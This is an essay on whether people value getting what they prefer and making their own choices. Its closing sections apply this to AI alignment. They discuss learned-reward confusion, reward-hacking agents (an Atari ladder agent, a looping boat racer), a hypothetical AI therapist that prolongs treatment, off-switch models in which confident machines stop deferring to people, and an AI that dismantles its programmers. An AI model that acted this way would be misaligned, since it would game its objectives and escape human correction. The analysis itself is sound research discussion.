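Suppose Ruth wants to practise the trumpet at eleven at night and her neighbour Omar wants to sleep. She could play without a mute, play with one, or not play. The numbers show how much each person wants each option.

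| | Ruth | Omar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play openly | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Play with a mute | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Don't play | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Before she thinks about Omar, Ruth prefers to play openly. Then she imagines lying in his bed with his job to go to in the morning. By premise 3, she now has a second set of preferences about what should happen if she were Omar, with strengths of 0 for playing openly, 6 for using the mute and 7 for not playing. Her judgement has to cover both positions, so she adds the two sets together and concludes that she should use the mute. If Omar were a heavy sleeper and cared only a seventh as much, the totals would be 3 for playing openly, about 2.9 for the mute and 1 for not playing, so she could play openly.

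Adding Ruth's numbers to Omar's assumes that they are on the same scale. Hare's argument partly justifies this assumption, because by the end both sets of numbers describe Ruth's preferences, and people compare the strengths of their own preferences all the time. But the comparison is only accurate if she has imagined Omar's preferences at the right strength.

Of the three arguments, only Hare's leads directly to a general concern for preference satisfaction. If it works, Ruth will want Omar to get what he wants because he wants it, so if his tastes change, what she wants for him will change too.

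However, premise 3 seems to be false. Ruth knows that if she were drunk she would badly want to drive home, but she now wants someone to take her keys if that happens. Hare could reply that the drunken preference rests on a mistake about the danger and shouldn't count. But suppose Ruth also knows that if she had her cousin's temperament, she would badly want an old rival to lose his job, even if she knew all the facts. She may still hope that she wouldn't get her way if she ever became that bitter.

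Hare's principle is more plausible for pain. It is hard to imagine vividly what a burn would feel like and not mind whether one gets burned. Hare could say that someone who knows what another person wants but isn't moved by it hasn't fully imagined that person's position. This would apply to the servant who works out what his hated master wants. But if fully imagining a preference includes coming to share it, the premise is true by definition, and Ruth's twin can ask why she should imagine other people's preferences that way when she could just predict them.

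Smith says Hare was plainly wrong to claim that the principle is true just because of what the words mean. Hare could have defended it as a requirement of rationality, so that anyone who knows what she would want and doesn't now want it is irrational. But he would then have had to give up the view he shared with Hume, which he was reluctant to do. He had always accepted that "amoralists", who make no moral judgements, could exist without being irrational. So even if premise 3 were true, the twin could avoid the conclusion by not making moral judgements.

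Earlier in his career, Hare also allowed that someone could imagine everyone's position and still stick to an ideal that frustrated most people's preferences. He called such people "fanatics" and later used the 1981 principle to argue that they must be either ignorant or inconsistent. Without the principle, they are neither, and it is hard to see why everyone who isn't a utilitarian should be called a fanatic.

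### When the thing wanted seems worthless

Hare concludes that preferences count according to their strength, whatever they are for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests this idea with Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and would still want this after any amount of reflection. Someone who wants to be kind to Clippy could give it paperclips or something she thinks is better, such as pleasure.

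If someone gives Clippy what she thinks is better for it instead of what it wants, she seems to be imposing her own tastes. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that nothing is good or bad for anyone independently of people's attitudes. On that assumption, there is no fact about Clippy's good that the giver could claim to know better than Clippy does. Likewise, a grandmother who gives a boy a guide to wildflowers when he wants a games console can't claim to know better than he does what is good for him. Carlsmith says he would be annoyed if someone sent him on a luxury cruise for his own sake when they could instead have raised humanity's chance of reaching a utopia by five percentage points, even though he would never see the utopia.

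People who think some things are good for us whether or not we want them could say that the grandmother may be right. They would still have to explain why it seems unkind to ignore what someone wants after careful reflection.

But giving everyone what they want has strange results too. Carlsmith imagines a man who longs for a distant box to contain an even number of tennis balls, though he will never find out if it does. Carlsmith would happily add a ball, partly because he can imagine caring about it as the man does. He feels much the same about Clippy when he pictures it lying awake hoping for more paperclips, but he loses most of his sympathy when he pictures it as an unconscious factory that turns metal into paperclips. If he cared about satisfying preferences as such, it shouldn't matter whether Clippy is conscious, assuming that something unconscious can have preferences.

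The results are worse when large numbers share a preference. If enough paperclip-lovers lived around distant stars, a person who wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible would have to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, even if the paperclip-lovers never found out. If enough sadists wanted someone to suffer in a patch of desert they would never see, she would have to make someone suffer. She could refuse to count the sadists' preferences, but then she would be choosing which preferences deserve to count, which she had hoped to avoid.

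Carlsmith concludes that benevolent people should accept that they are, to some extent, offering others what they themselves believe in. He thinks they shouldn't force it on anyone and should lean strongly towards giving the boy his console. Someone who values joy and friendship can offer these to the many people who want them, and needn't devote her life to making paperclips.

The tennis ball example is still some evidence that Carlsmith cares about other people's preferences as such. He wants to add the extra ball only because the man wants it there, and nobody benefits from it in any ordinary sense. But his concern depends on whether the other being has feelings and on what it wants. Nothing obliges him to extend it to the sadists. He can fully imagine their position and still refuse to count what they want, though Hare's argument implies that this is inconsistent.

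### Respecting a choice and promoting satisfaction

Promoting the satisfaction of a preference means helping to bring about what someone wants, while respecting a choice can mean just leaving it to the person whose choice it is. For example, someone who refuses to make paperclips for Clippy might still think it wrong to stop Clippy from making them out of its own metal.

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, explains the difference with the example of parents who want their daughter to eat broccoli. When she is very young, they can properly decide on the basis of her welfare alone, and her protests matter only as a sign of how unpleasant she will find it. When she visits as a middle-aged woman, they can't treat her like this. Darwall thinks it would be disrespectful to press her to eat her greens even if doing so would make her better off, after taking into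 account that making her own decisions is good for her.

The daughter could object that she will be better off if her parents let her choose what to eat. If that is true, anyone who can help her get that choice has a reason to do so. She could instead tell her parents that what she eats is up to her. According to Darwall, this gives them a different kind of reason, which depends on her authority to make demands of them and to hold them accountable if they ignore her. They would have this reason even if she were wrong about what was good for her.

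Another of Darwall's examples shows the difference between respecting autonomy and promoting it. Suppose that if you interfere with Anna's choice, Ben will be so shocked that he gives up his plan to interfere with Clara's in the same way. There will be one interference whatever you do. If your only aim is to minimize interference, you have no reason to prefer either outcome. If Ben would also give up a plan to interfere with a fourth person, you should interfere with Anna. But if Anna has a claim against you, you have a reason not to interfere with her yourself, even if Ben will then interfere with Clara.

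Darwall also suspects that many philosophers and economists moved from pleasure to preferences during the twentieth century mainly because they were attracted by the idea that people are entitled to something like a vote on matters that concern them, not because they had changed their minds about what makes people well off. He finds it implausible that welfare consists in getting what one wants, since people care about many things that hardly benefit them, such as the state of the planet long after they are dead. If he is right about the shift, people who say that they value preference satisfaction may really value letting others decide for themselves. Darwall offers no historical evidence for this conjecture, but it fits the experiments in which people paid to choose between options they liked equally.

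Respect is still ambiguous, because people's choices don't always match their preferences. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought that a passer-by could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The passer-by overrides the man's choice in order to satisfy his preference. In *Respect for what?*, Grill argues that we should respect both choices and preferences, and give extra weight to preferences that are informed and coherent. He thinks that people's choices are part of who they are even when they rest on mistakes. Someone who breaks a badly placed vase through no fault of her own will usually pick up the pieces and tell the owner she is sorry. So on Grill's view there is some reason not to seize the man, though presumably not enough to let him fall.

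Darwall, like Korsgaard, looks for the source of this authority in what people presuppose when they deal with one another. Someone who demands that others leave her alone assumes that they can recognise and act on her demand as free and rational people. She claims this authority simply as a free and rational person, so she can't consistently deny it to the people she addresses. This argument assumes less than Korsgaard's, because it applies only to people who make such demands. An egoist could avoid it by relying on threats and bargains, but she would have to give up complaining that anyone had wronged her.

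If Darwall is right, the machine would wrong Ruth by taking over her decisions without asking, however well it chose. But it has asked, and her authority over her own life includes the authority to say yes, as her twin does. Darwall adds that people can fail to respect themselves by deferring too readily to others. So the twin may be making a mistake if she accepts because she thinks her own wishes count for little, but not if she is just tired of choosing.

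## Would the concern survive reflection?

Korsgaard, Smith and Hare tried to argue people into caring about choices or preferences they had ignored. People could also reason their way out of such a concern. Ruth already cares about getting what she prefers, but if she asks herself what is good about getting it, she may have no answer, or may name only the particular things she wants.

### The man who turns on radios

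The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on a radio whenever he saw that it was off. He didn't want to hear music, news, or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, assume that he would stay out of a room if he believed its radios were wired with explosives, so the state isn't just a reflex. Quinn concluded that the state might explain why he turned on a radio but gave him no reason to do it, even when doing it had no downside.

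Smithies and Weiss argue for Quinn's view. They hold that a person has a reason to do something only if reflection would make it rational for her to believe that she has one. They use "reason" to mean something that counts in favour of an act given what the person knows, even if other considerations outweigh it. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't enjoy turning on radios and that nobody benefits. He may notice that he keeps doing it, but that doesn't count in favour of doing it again.

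Economists who infer preferences from choices might say that this man prefers radios to be on. Suppose he is Ruth's neighbour, and she waters his plants while he is away. If she cared about satisfying people's preferences whatever they were, she would have some reason to turn on his radios before she left. Most people would probably see no point in it. Yet Carlsmith would happily add the tennis ball to the distant box. One difference is that the radio man, unlike the man who wants the ball there, doesn't long for anything. So people who think they care about preferences as such may find that they don't care about satisfying a bare disposition to choose.

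Ruth's general concern for satisfaction could turn out to be like the radio man's urge to turn on radios. She might find that, besides wanting each particular thing, she is disposed to bring about whatever she prefers, yet be unable to see anything good in satisfying her preferences as such. Whether she would then have a reason to act on the concern depends on what the radio man lacks.

Quinn thought the man with an urge to turn on radios lacked a belief that doing so would lead to something good. T. M. Scanlon similarly thinks the urge is bizarre because the man sees nothing good about radios being on. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a feeling of attraction. If he felt attracted to turning on radios for its own sake, they argue, he would have some reason to do it, even if he believed it was worthless. They distinguish attraction from compulsion, since someone with an irresistible urge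 to vomit doesn't feel positively about vomiting. They accept that a man with a yen to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, though the prospect of being sick gives him a much stronger reason not to.

On this view, Ruth's concern could easily survive reflection. If the thought of her wishes coming true attracts her for its own sake, she has a reason to act on it and needn't justify the attraction. But Smithies and Weiss count only attractions that don't rest on other attractions. If the thought appeals to Ruth only because she expects to enjoy getting what she wants, the attraction gives her no reason beyond the one she already has to enjoy herself. On Quinn's view, she must also believe that getting what she prefers is good in some way.

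### Reasons from the wanting or from the thing wanted

Scanlon and Parfit deny that wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) contrasts two theories. On a desire-based theory, a person has a reason to do something because it might fulfil one of her present desires, or because she would be motivated to do it after informed deliberation. On a value-based theory, she has a reason because something about the result makes it worth achieving.

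Suppose Ruth wants her sick friend to recover and could bring her some medicine. A desire theorist would say that Ruth's reason to bring it comes from her desire for the recovery. On Parfit's view, the reason comes from the fact that the illness is bad for her friend, and Ruth's desire isn't part of it. The same fact gives Ruth a reason to want the recovery, and she would have a reason to help even if she didn't care.

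Parfit rejects the view that reasons come from desires. He thinks many people believe it because they mostly want things that are in some way worth achieving, so the view usually recommends the same acts as his own. He also allows that desires matter indirectly. When someone wants a thing, getting it may please her, and not getting it may distress or distract her, but her reason then comes from these effects rather than from the desire itself.

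If Parfit is right, reflection would lead Ruth to replace her general concern with separate concerns about her friend's health, her own enjoyment, her peace of mind and so on. This would make little difference to most of her choices, but it would affect whether she should pay for her older self's burial rites, since paying for them would make nobody happier. Unless something else makes the rites worth having, she would have no reason to pay, and she might come to see her wish to pay as confused.

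Parfit later gave an argument, known as the All or None Argument, that desires never provide reasons. It goes roughly like this:

1. If desires give us reasons, all that matters is whether an act would fulfil what we want for its own sake after ideal deliberation. It doesn't matter what we want.
2. So either all such desires give us reasons, or none do.
3. If they all do, someone could have a decisive reason to put himself in agony for its own sake.
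4. Nobody could have a reason like that.
5. So no desires give us reasons.

A desire theorist could accept the reason for agony and add that hardly anyone would want agony after deliberating well, but it's awkward that the reason would still exist if anyone did. It seems easier to reject step 2. Philosophers who hold hybrid theories, on which both desires and values provide reasons, could say that a desire gives a reason only when its object isn't bad. Ruth's wish to satisfy her later preferences could then survive reflection when they are for harmless things like burials and tennis balls, but not when they are for agony. She would have to give up the idea that preferences count whatever they are for.

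### Matters of taste

Ruth prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but she doesn't think chocolate is the better flavour or that her sister, who prefers vanilla, is missing something. Her only reason to order chocolate seems to be that she prefers it. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) uses matters of mere taste like this to defend desire-based theories.

Parfit and Scanlon reply that Ruth's reason is the pleasure she will get from the chocolate. Sobel thinks this reintroduces desires, because on the most plausible account a pleasure is any feeling that a person wants in the right sort of way. He concludes that nobody has produced a plausible alternative to the desire-based account of these reasons. He also thinks it is hard to limit that account to flavours, since a theory on which desires give reasons about flavours and nothing else would look makeshift. Elsewhere, he defends the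 "Modest Claim" that when a person favours an option and accurately understands what it is like, her favouring it carries some weight.

Many of his opponents concede part of this. According to Kirwin, most philosophers who believe in values "out there" also think that some value arises from a person's own desires or preferences. Scanlon himself left open that desires might provide reasons in what he called "special, rather trivial cases". Heathwood, who quotes that remark, argues that value theorists needn't concede even this much. He holds that even if pleasure consists in wanting something and provides reasons, it doesn't follow that desires provide reasons in the way that matters to the dispute. An example shows how this could be true. Ruth craves chocolate now but will wish it were vanilla as soon as she tastes it. If her reason for choosing a flavor is the pleasure of having a taste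 she wants while she has it, she should order vanilla, even though she now wants chocolate.

Even if Sobel is right about ice cream, the example supports a general concern for satisfaction only for some preferences. Ruth wants chocolate on the condition that she likes it. If her taste changed, she would want vanilla and wouldn't think anything had gone wrong. But her desire for her friend's recovery isn't conditional on her continuing to want it. She now wants someone to take her friend the medicine even if a drug later makes Ruth indifferent to her. Ruth's concern that things go as she prefers, whatever she prefers, therefore looks most secure for tastes and least secure for the preferences that matter most to her. In those cases, she seems to care about the friend or the cause itself, and would not want her preference satisfied if it changed for the worse.

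### Preferences made out of reasons

Psychology matters to this dispute because preferences could be the starting point of human motivation or the result of something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A bare ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, so it gives little guidance about what a person would want in a new situation.

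They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each standard she cares about, such as beauty, honesty or health. She then weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, which gives her a preference. Finally, she acts on that preference. Many decisions skip the early stages because the person relies on habit, but we can still understand the habit in terms of her values.

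Suppose Ruth is choosing between a museum job and a teaching job. She finds the museum more interesting and teaching more secure, and she prefers the museum because the difference in interest matters more to her. Then she learns that the museum is about to close. Her values haven't changed, but she now prefers teaching. Someone who understood why she had preferred the museum would stop trying to get her a job there.

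If preferences are derivative in this way, reflection should shift Ruth's attention from her preferences to the values behind them. But this doesn't commit her to Parfit's view, because the reasons Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind include desires, such as an intrinsic desire to avoid pain, and acts of will, such as deciding to pursue a career. A desire theorist could agree that people construct most of their preferences, and say that they do so from more basic desires.

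Sometimes a person's values don't settle a choice. In an example from the same paper, a person must either stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either option is better, or that they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences have gaps like this. If the person chooses anyway, nobody could have worked out her choice from her values, however well they knew her. So the claim that preferences come from reasons weakens the case for satisfying preferences as such, but leaves room for letting people decide when their reasons don't settle the choice.

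### Could its origin discredit it?

Ruth might also begin to doubt her concern if she learned where it came from. In a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any grounds for it.

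Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has affected human values in a similar way. As Dale and Saad present it, her argument runs:

1. Natural selection shaped our values to a significant extent.
2. We have no reason to believe that knowing the truth about what is valuable would have helped our ancestors to reproduce.
3. So if that truth is independent of our attitudes, it is extremely unlikely that our values track it.

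Street rejected the idea that values are independent of us, but she didn't conclude that nothing is valuable. She defended constructivism, on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would yield when applied to people's actual attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about which fork to use, because our attitudes determine which one is correct.

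The argument applies to all values, including a concern for preference satisfaction. That makes it a poor reason to give up this concern in particular, since Ruth would have equal reason to doubt that agony is bad. Other debunking arguments have narrower targets. Dale and Saad list several, including arguments against egoism, retribution and favouring one's own species, but none against respect for preferences.

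Someone making a narrower argument would have to show that natural selection produced this concern. That is plausible for some similar motives. Liking to have options might have helped animals to eat, as Catania suggested about pigeons, and attention to other people's wishes might have helped our ancestors to cooperate. It is less plausible for a wish that one's preferences be satisfied, whatever they are. An animal that wants food and safety will pursue them without any further wish about its own wants, so the further wish would have done little to help it survive or reproduce. The wish could instead be a by-product of language and self-consciousness. That wouldn't make it a reliable guide to the truth, but the argument against it would then have little to do with evolution.

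How much a debunking argument should worry Ruth also depends on what she claims about her concern. If she thinks that satisfying preferences is good whether or not anyone cares about it, she needs some reason to trust that judgement. But if she regards the concern as just something she cares about, she isn't making a claim that the argument could undermine, and she can go on caring, just as people still like sugar after they hear why their ancestors needed it.

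Origins can still matter to someone who agrees with Street. Dale and Saad give the example of a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose the moral facts are whatever she would accept after full reflection, and that she would drop this belief if she knew how it evolved. Then the evolutionary evidence counts against the belief even though her own attitudes are the standard. Likewise, on this view Ruth is wrong to mind about her choices if, and only if, she would stop minding on learning that she had inherited the feeling from animals that needed spare food sources.

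Dale and Saad are mainly interested in what this means for AI. They observe that human preferences are a convenient target for alignment, since researchers have established ways to measure them, represent them formally and extract them from data. But their convenience doesn't make them the right target. Some people are sadists, and given humanity's moral record, Dale and Saad think aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

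Dale and Saad argue that an AI system aimed at human preferences would still have to deal with debunking arguments. People may want it to take such arguments into account, or to defer to experts who do. If the target is what people would prefer with full information, that information includes the origins of their values. Debunking could also change whose preferences count. For example, if people want to exclude digital minds because of a bias that comes from the kinds of cooperation open to our ancestors, discrediting that bias would extend respect for preferences to more beings. Dale and Saad still think an AI system should err towards changing its values too little, because responding wrongly to one of these arguments could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous system safe.

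### Where reflection ends up

There may be no fact about what Ruth would conclude if she reflected for long enough. In *Humans are not agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone who doesn't want to live past a hundred but who will want, every year, to live until the next. These preferences conflict, and the person has no settled view about which should take priority. If he first meets a philosopher who favours long-term preferences, he will argue for a while, agree, and never change his mind. He will settle on short-term preferences instead if he first meets a philosopher who favours those, so whoever arranges the meetings decides what he concludes.

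A simple model shows how this could happen to a careful thinker. Let x be the weight that Ruth gives to deciding for herself, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). Suppose that she finds considerations more convincing when they fit what she already thinks, so that each period of reflection changes x to

x′ = 3x² − 2x³

If she starts at 0.6, she moves to 0.648, then to about 0.716, and eventually approaches 1. If she starts at 0.4, she moves to 0.352, then to about 0.284, and eventually approaches 0. Reflection would therefore lead two people with fairly similar views to opposite extremes.

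The order of arguments matters too. Suppose Ruth starts with x at exactly 0.5 and reads two essays, one that raises x by 0.2 and one that lowers it by 0.2, and reflects after each.

| | After the first essay | After reflection | After the second essay | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the essay for autonomy first | 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.584 | Approaches 1 |
| Reads the essay against autonomy first | 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.416 | Approaches 0 |

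If she read both essays before reflecting, they would cancel out and leave her at 0.5. Nobody has shown that people's values follow this formula. People who actively looked for objections to their own views might converge, but reflection alone doesn't guarantee it.

One remedy is to tell Ruth that her conclusion depends on what she reads first. She may then decide to proceed differently, for example by giving both sides equal attention. This would probably help, but her new decision might depend on how someone described the problem to her. People who notice a conflict among their values may also settle it by how they feel or what their friends think, rather than by any principle.

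### Letting people's own standards decide

Armstrong responds by looking to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how they should change. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he suggests that an AI system should treat something as a bias only if the person sees it as one, at some level. If a man is prejudiced and wishes he weren't, the prejudice doesn't count as part of what he really wants. Under this proposal, the system would treat Ruth's reluctance to hand over her decisions as an error only if she saw it as one. If her twin saw the same feeling as an error and Ruth didn't, the system should treat the sisters differently.

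When preferences at different levels conflict, the higher-level one generally takes precedence. Armstrong illustrates this with a diner who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most people would not want to choose this way, so they have a meta-preference that options they don't take shouldn't affect their choice. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy violates the same rule, because she would have taken a different slice if the largest one hadn't been there. She can reasonably endorse her choice at a still higher level, as an exception to the rule.

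To stop the system from shaping the standards it is meant to follow, he suggests that it learn them from data it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. In a later version, he would combine a person's preferences according to how strongly she holds them, and let strong meta-preferences change how they are combined. He would ignore attitudes that people form only in extreme situations, such as under drugs or after brain surgery, since almost anyone can come to endorse almost anything in the right circumstances. He admits that some details are arbitrary, including how strong a meta-preference must be before it changes the method. He aims for an adequate result because he doubts that a best one exists.

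Wei Dai, who has written widely on philosophical problems in AI safety, objected that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. He would worry less if Armstrong applied the method to someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. Other people might not want to question their beliefs, or might want to defer to a bad authority, and the method would build their values on that basis. Even reasonable people have different meta-preferences, which would probably lead them to different values, and they can't all be right if there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks.

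Armstrong replied that in the bad cases he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences than to their meta-preferences. This may often produce better results, but someone has to decide which cases are bad. A man who sincerely wants to obey his sect's leader in everything wouldn't agree that his case is bad. To overrule him, Armstrong needs a standard that doesn't come from the man's meta-preferences.

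Dai accepts that some views of ethics would require a kind of paternalism about how people do philosophy. That is hard to combine with respect for what they want. He has a small hope that people will eventually find a method for philosophy, as they have for mathematics and science, that nearly all careful thinkers recognise as right. Armstrong doubts that there is an independent moral truth to find with such a method, so on his view less is lost if different people end up with different values.

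### What "arbitrary" can mean

Suppose Ruth and her twin both reflect for many years without making mistakes, and only Ruth still cares about having her preferences satisfied and respected. If there is a truth about whether this concern is worth having, at least one of them may have missed it because of an unlucky starting point. In that case the concern would not be arbitrary, but neither sister could tell by further thought which of them was right.

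If there is no such truth, the concern is arbitrary by the definition used so far, since an equally rational person lacks it. But Ruth may still be able to defend it by showing how it fits her views about friendship, about how parents should treat grown children, and about why promises to the dead matter. Her twin understands this defence but isn't persuaded, because she doesn't share those views. Similarly, a woman can explain what she loves about her oldest friend without thinking that people who love someone else are making a mistake.

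Ruth's position would be weaker if she learned that reading the same essays in the opposite order would have led her to agree with her twin, because she could no longer claim even that her own starting point favoured the concern. She would then have a reason to be less confident in it, and perhaps to be wary of fixing her values permanently. But she wouldn't have a reason to drop it, because the indifference she would otherwise have reached has no better support.

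Agreement among humans wouldn't settle whether the concern is arbitrary either. If every human kept the concern after reflecting, or every human dropped it, the explanation might be that humans start out with similar motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, expects people who reflect to drop their respect for the preferences of existing weak agents. Showing that the concern isn't arbitrary would require an argument that also convinced a reasoner who started from different motives.

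## What an AI gets wrong if it mistakes a means for an end

Ruth may never find out whether she values making her own decisions for its own sake, but an AI that serves her has to assume something about it. If it assumes she values deciding only as a means to good results, it will leave decisions to her while she makes them better than it can, and take over once it predicts her well. That is a mistake if she values deciding for its own sake. If she values deciding only for its results and the AI treats it as an end, it will keep offering her choices that no longer help her, even when making them gets in the way of the results she wants.

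### Rewarding the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) start *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she simply likes vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

Their model gives each state of the world a reward and a value. The reward is how good the state is in itself. The value is how much reward, above the long-run average, someone can expect from that state onwards if things go as well as possible. An assistant confuses means with ends if the reward function it has learned, r̂, is a blend of the two:

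r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V

Here r is the true reward, V is the value, and β is the degree of confusion, which is above 0 and at most 1. Adding a constant to r̂ or multiplying it by a positive number makes no difference.

Their main example has three states, which we can illustrate with made-up numbers for Ruth's holidays. A day at work is worth 0 to her, and after each one there is a 1% chance that she can start planning a trip. A day of planning is tedious and worth −1. The next day she can either plan some more or take a one-day holiday, which is worth 100, and then return to work. If she always takes the holiday, the average cycle lasts 102 days, with 100 days of work, one of planning and one of holiday. Its total value is 99, or about 0.97 a day.

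Suppose the assistant notices how readily Ruth starts planning and scores a day of planning at 5 instead of −1. By this scoring, going on the holidays is worth 105 every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while planning forever is worth 5 a day. So it keeps her planning forever, which is really worth −1 a day, the worst result possible. A score of 1 would be enough to cause this. Planning has nearly as much value as the holiday because it leads straight to one, so a β of just over 0.02 produces the same outcome.

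Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example, any confusion, however small, will lead the assistant to choose the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the chances to pursue it are rare enough. They identify two features that make an environment sensitive to this error. First, some states with a high reward, such as holidays, are hard to visit often. Second, other states, such as planning, are easy to visit often and have a high value, but their own reward is well below average.

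Ruth keeps both the mountains and the sea open because she doesn't yet know which she will prefer. An assistant that concluded she values having options for its own sake could fail her, because it would have a reason never to book either one.

A common way of training AI systems can cause this confusion. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the system works out which rewards would explain their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clips. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip ends, so Ruth might prefer a clip that ends in planning because a holiday comes next. They show that, with unlimited data, the system learns V itself, up to a constant, if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. In the holiday example, the assistant would then keep Ruth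 planning even if the holiday were worth only 1.02.

The theorem about small degrees of confusion covers only the three-state example, and real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. But they describe similar behaviour in video games. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In one game, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward function rewarded being close to the key. Designers can make the same mistake when they write a reward function by hand. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course drove in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly.

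A more worrying, though hypothetical, example is an AI therapist that treats patients who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to delay washing for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI has learned to value the short delays for their own sake, it may keep asking for them and never cure anyone, because a cured patient would no longer need the AI.

### The off-switch game

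These results concern only the error of treating a means as an end. The opposite error appears in a game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues devised in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

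Suppose Ruth's machine is considering accepting a job for her. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that this is worth 10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Accepting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine asks, and Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring to her is worth

0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.4 · e · 10 = 6 − 10e

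So deferring beats acting as long as e is below 0.4.

If the machine instead assigns a probability p of at least 0.5 to the job being good for Ruth, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if Ruth is less likely to be wrong than the machine. When the machine is certain that the job is worth 10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10e, so it never gains by deferring.

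Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring, and does better if it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. But a robot that is certain what the person wants has no reason to defer to someone who might make a mistake. The researchers think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let the child switch it off.

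The machine's estimate of its own chance of error therefore matters a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, but that designers can't solve this by making it as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little human error it can take to end deference. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks its worth to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth only slightly more, 40.5, because there is only a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel, and even then she would dislike it only mildly. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking once e is above about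 1.2%. The error rate could easily exceed that if Alice misjudges what she wants or Rob mishears her.

Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. If she is wrong 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to her answer, but he will book the hotel whatever she says, so she is consulted without deciding anything. Even Rob's incentive to listen depends on assumptions about him, such as that he maximises expected utility. Some agents that give extra weight to the worst case prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them.

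*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, describes an extreme case of this worry. A sufficiently advanced AI that is unsure of its goals, and believes they depend on its programmers, might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them and then do whatever scored best. In a model where deference has only instrumental value, the programmers are only a source of information.

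### Putting a value on the decision

The game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe doesn't account for a person's wish to decide. To illustrate with an example that isn't in their paper, suppose Ruth values deciding about the job herself at c. Deferring to her is then worth c more. If the machine is certain that the job is worth 10, deferring beats acting when 10 − 10e + c > 10, which means c > 10e. The table shows the results when Ruth is wrong 5% of the time (e = 0.05).

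| Probability that the job is good for her | Act | Defer, if c = 0 | Defer, if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

If c is 0, the machine stops deferring somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99. If c is 1, it always defers, because 1 is greater than 10 · 0.05. A machine that left out c would take over from Ruth just as it became good at predicting her, and it would calculate that this served her better.

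However, c gives only limited protection. If the job were worth 1,000 or −1,000 to her, c would have to exceed 50 before a machine that was certain would defer. Ruth may care more about making important decisions herself, so c could grow with the stakes, but we can't infer how fast from what people paid for control in experiments with small bets. For some people c is negative. If Ruth's twin would pay 1 to avoid deciding, the machine should decide for her at a confidence of 0.9, since asking her is worth only 7.5.

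The machine could also go wrong by adding c for every decision Ruth makes. Ten trivial questions would then be worth as much as a good job, and the machine would have a reason to keep inventing questions, much as the assistant kept her planning. A better rule would subtract c whenever the machine takes a decision away from her, which would give it a reason to leave her decisions alone but not to create new ones.

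Suppose the machine is certain about the job but unsure about c. If it assumes c is 0 when it is really 1, it acts without asking. If it assumes c is 1 when it is really 0, it asks. Either mistake leaves Ruth 0.5 worse off than the right choice would have. But a person who doesn't want to be asked can say so, whereas someone whose machine has stopped asking may have no occasion to object. This is a reason to err towards asking, provided the machine accepts "you choose" as an answer.

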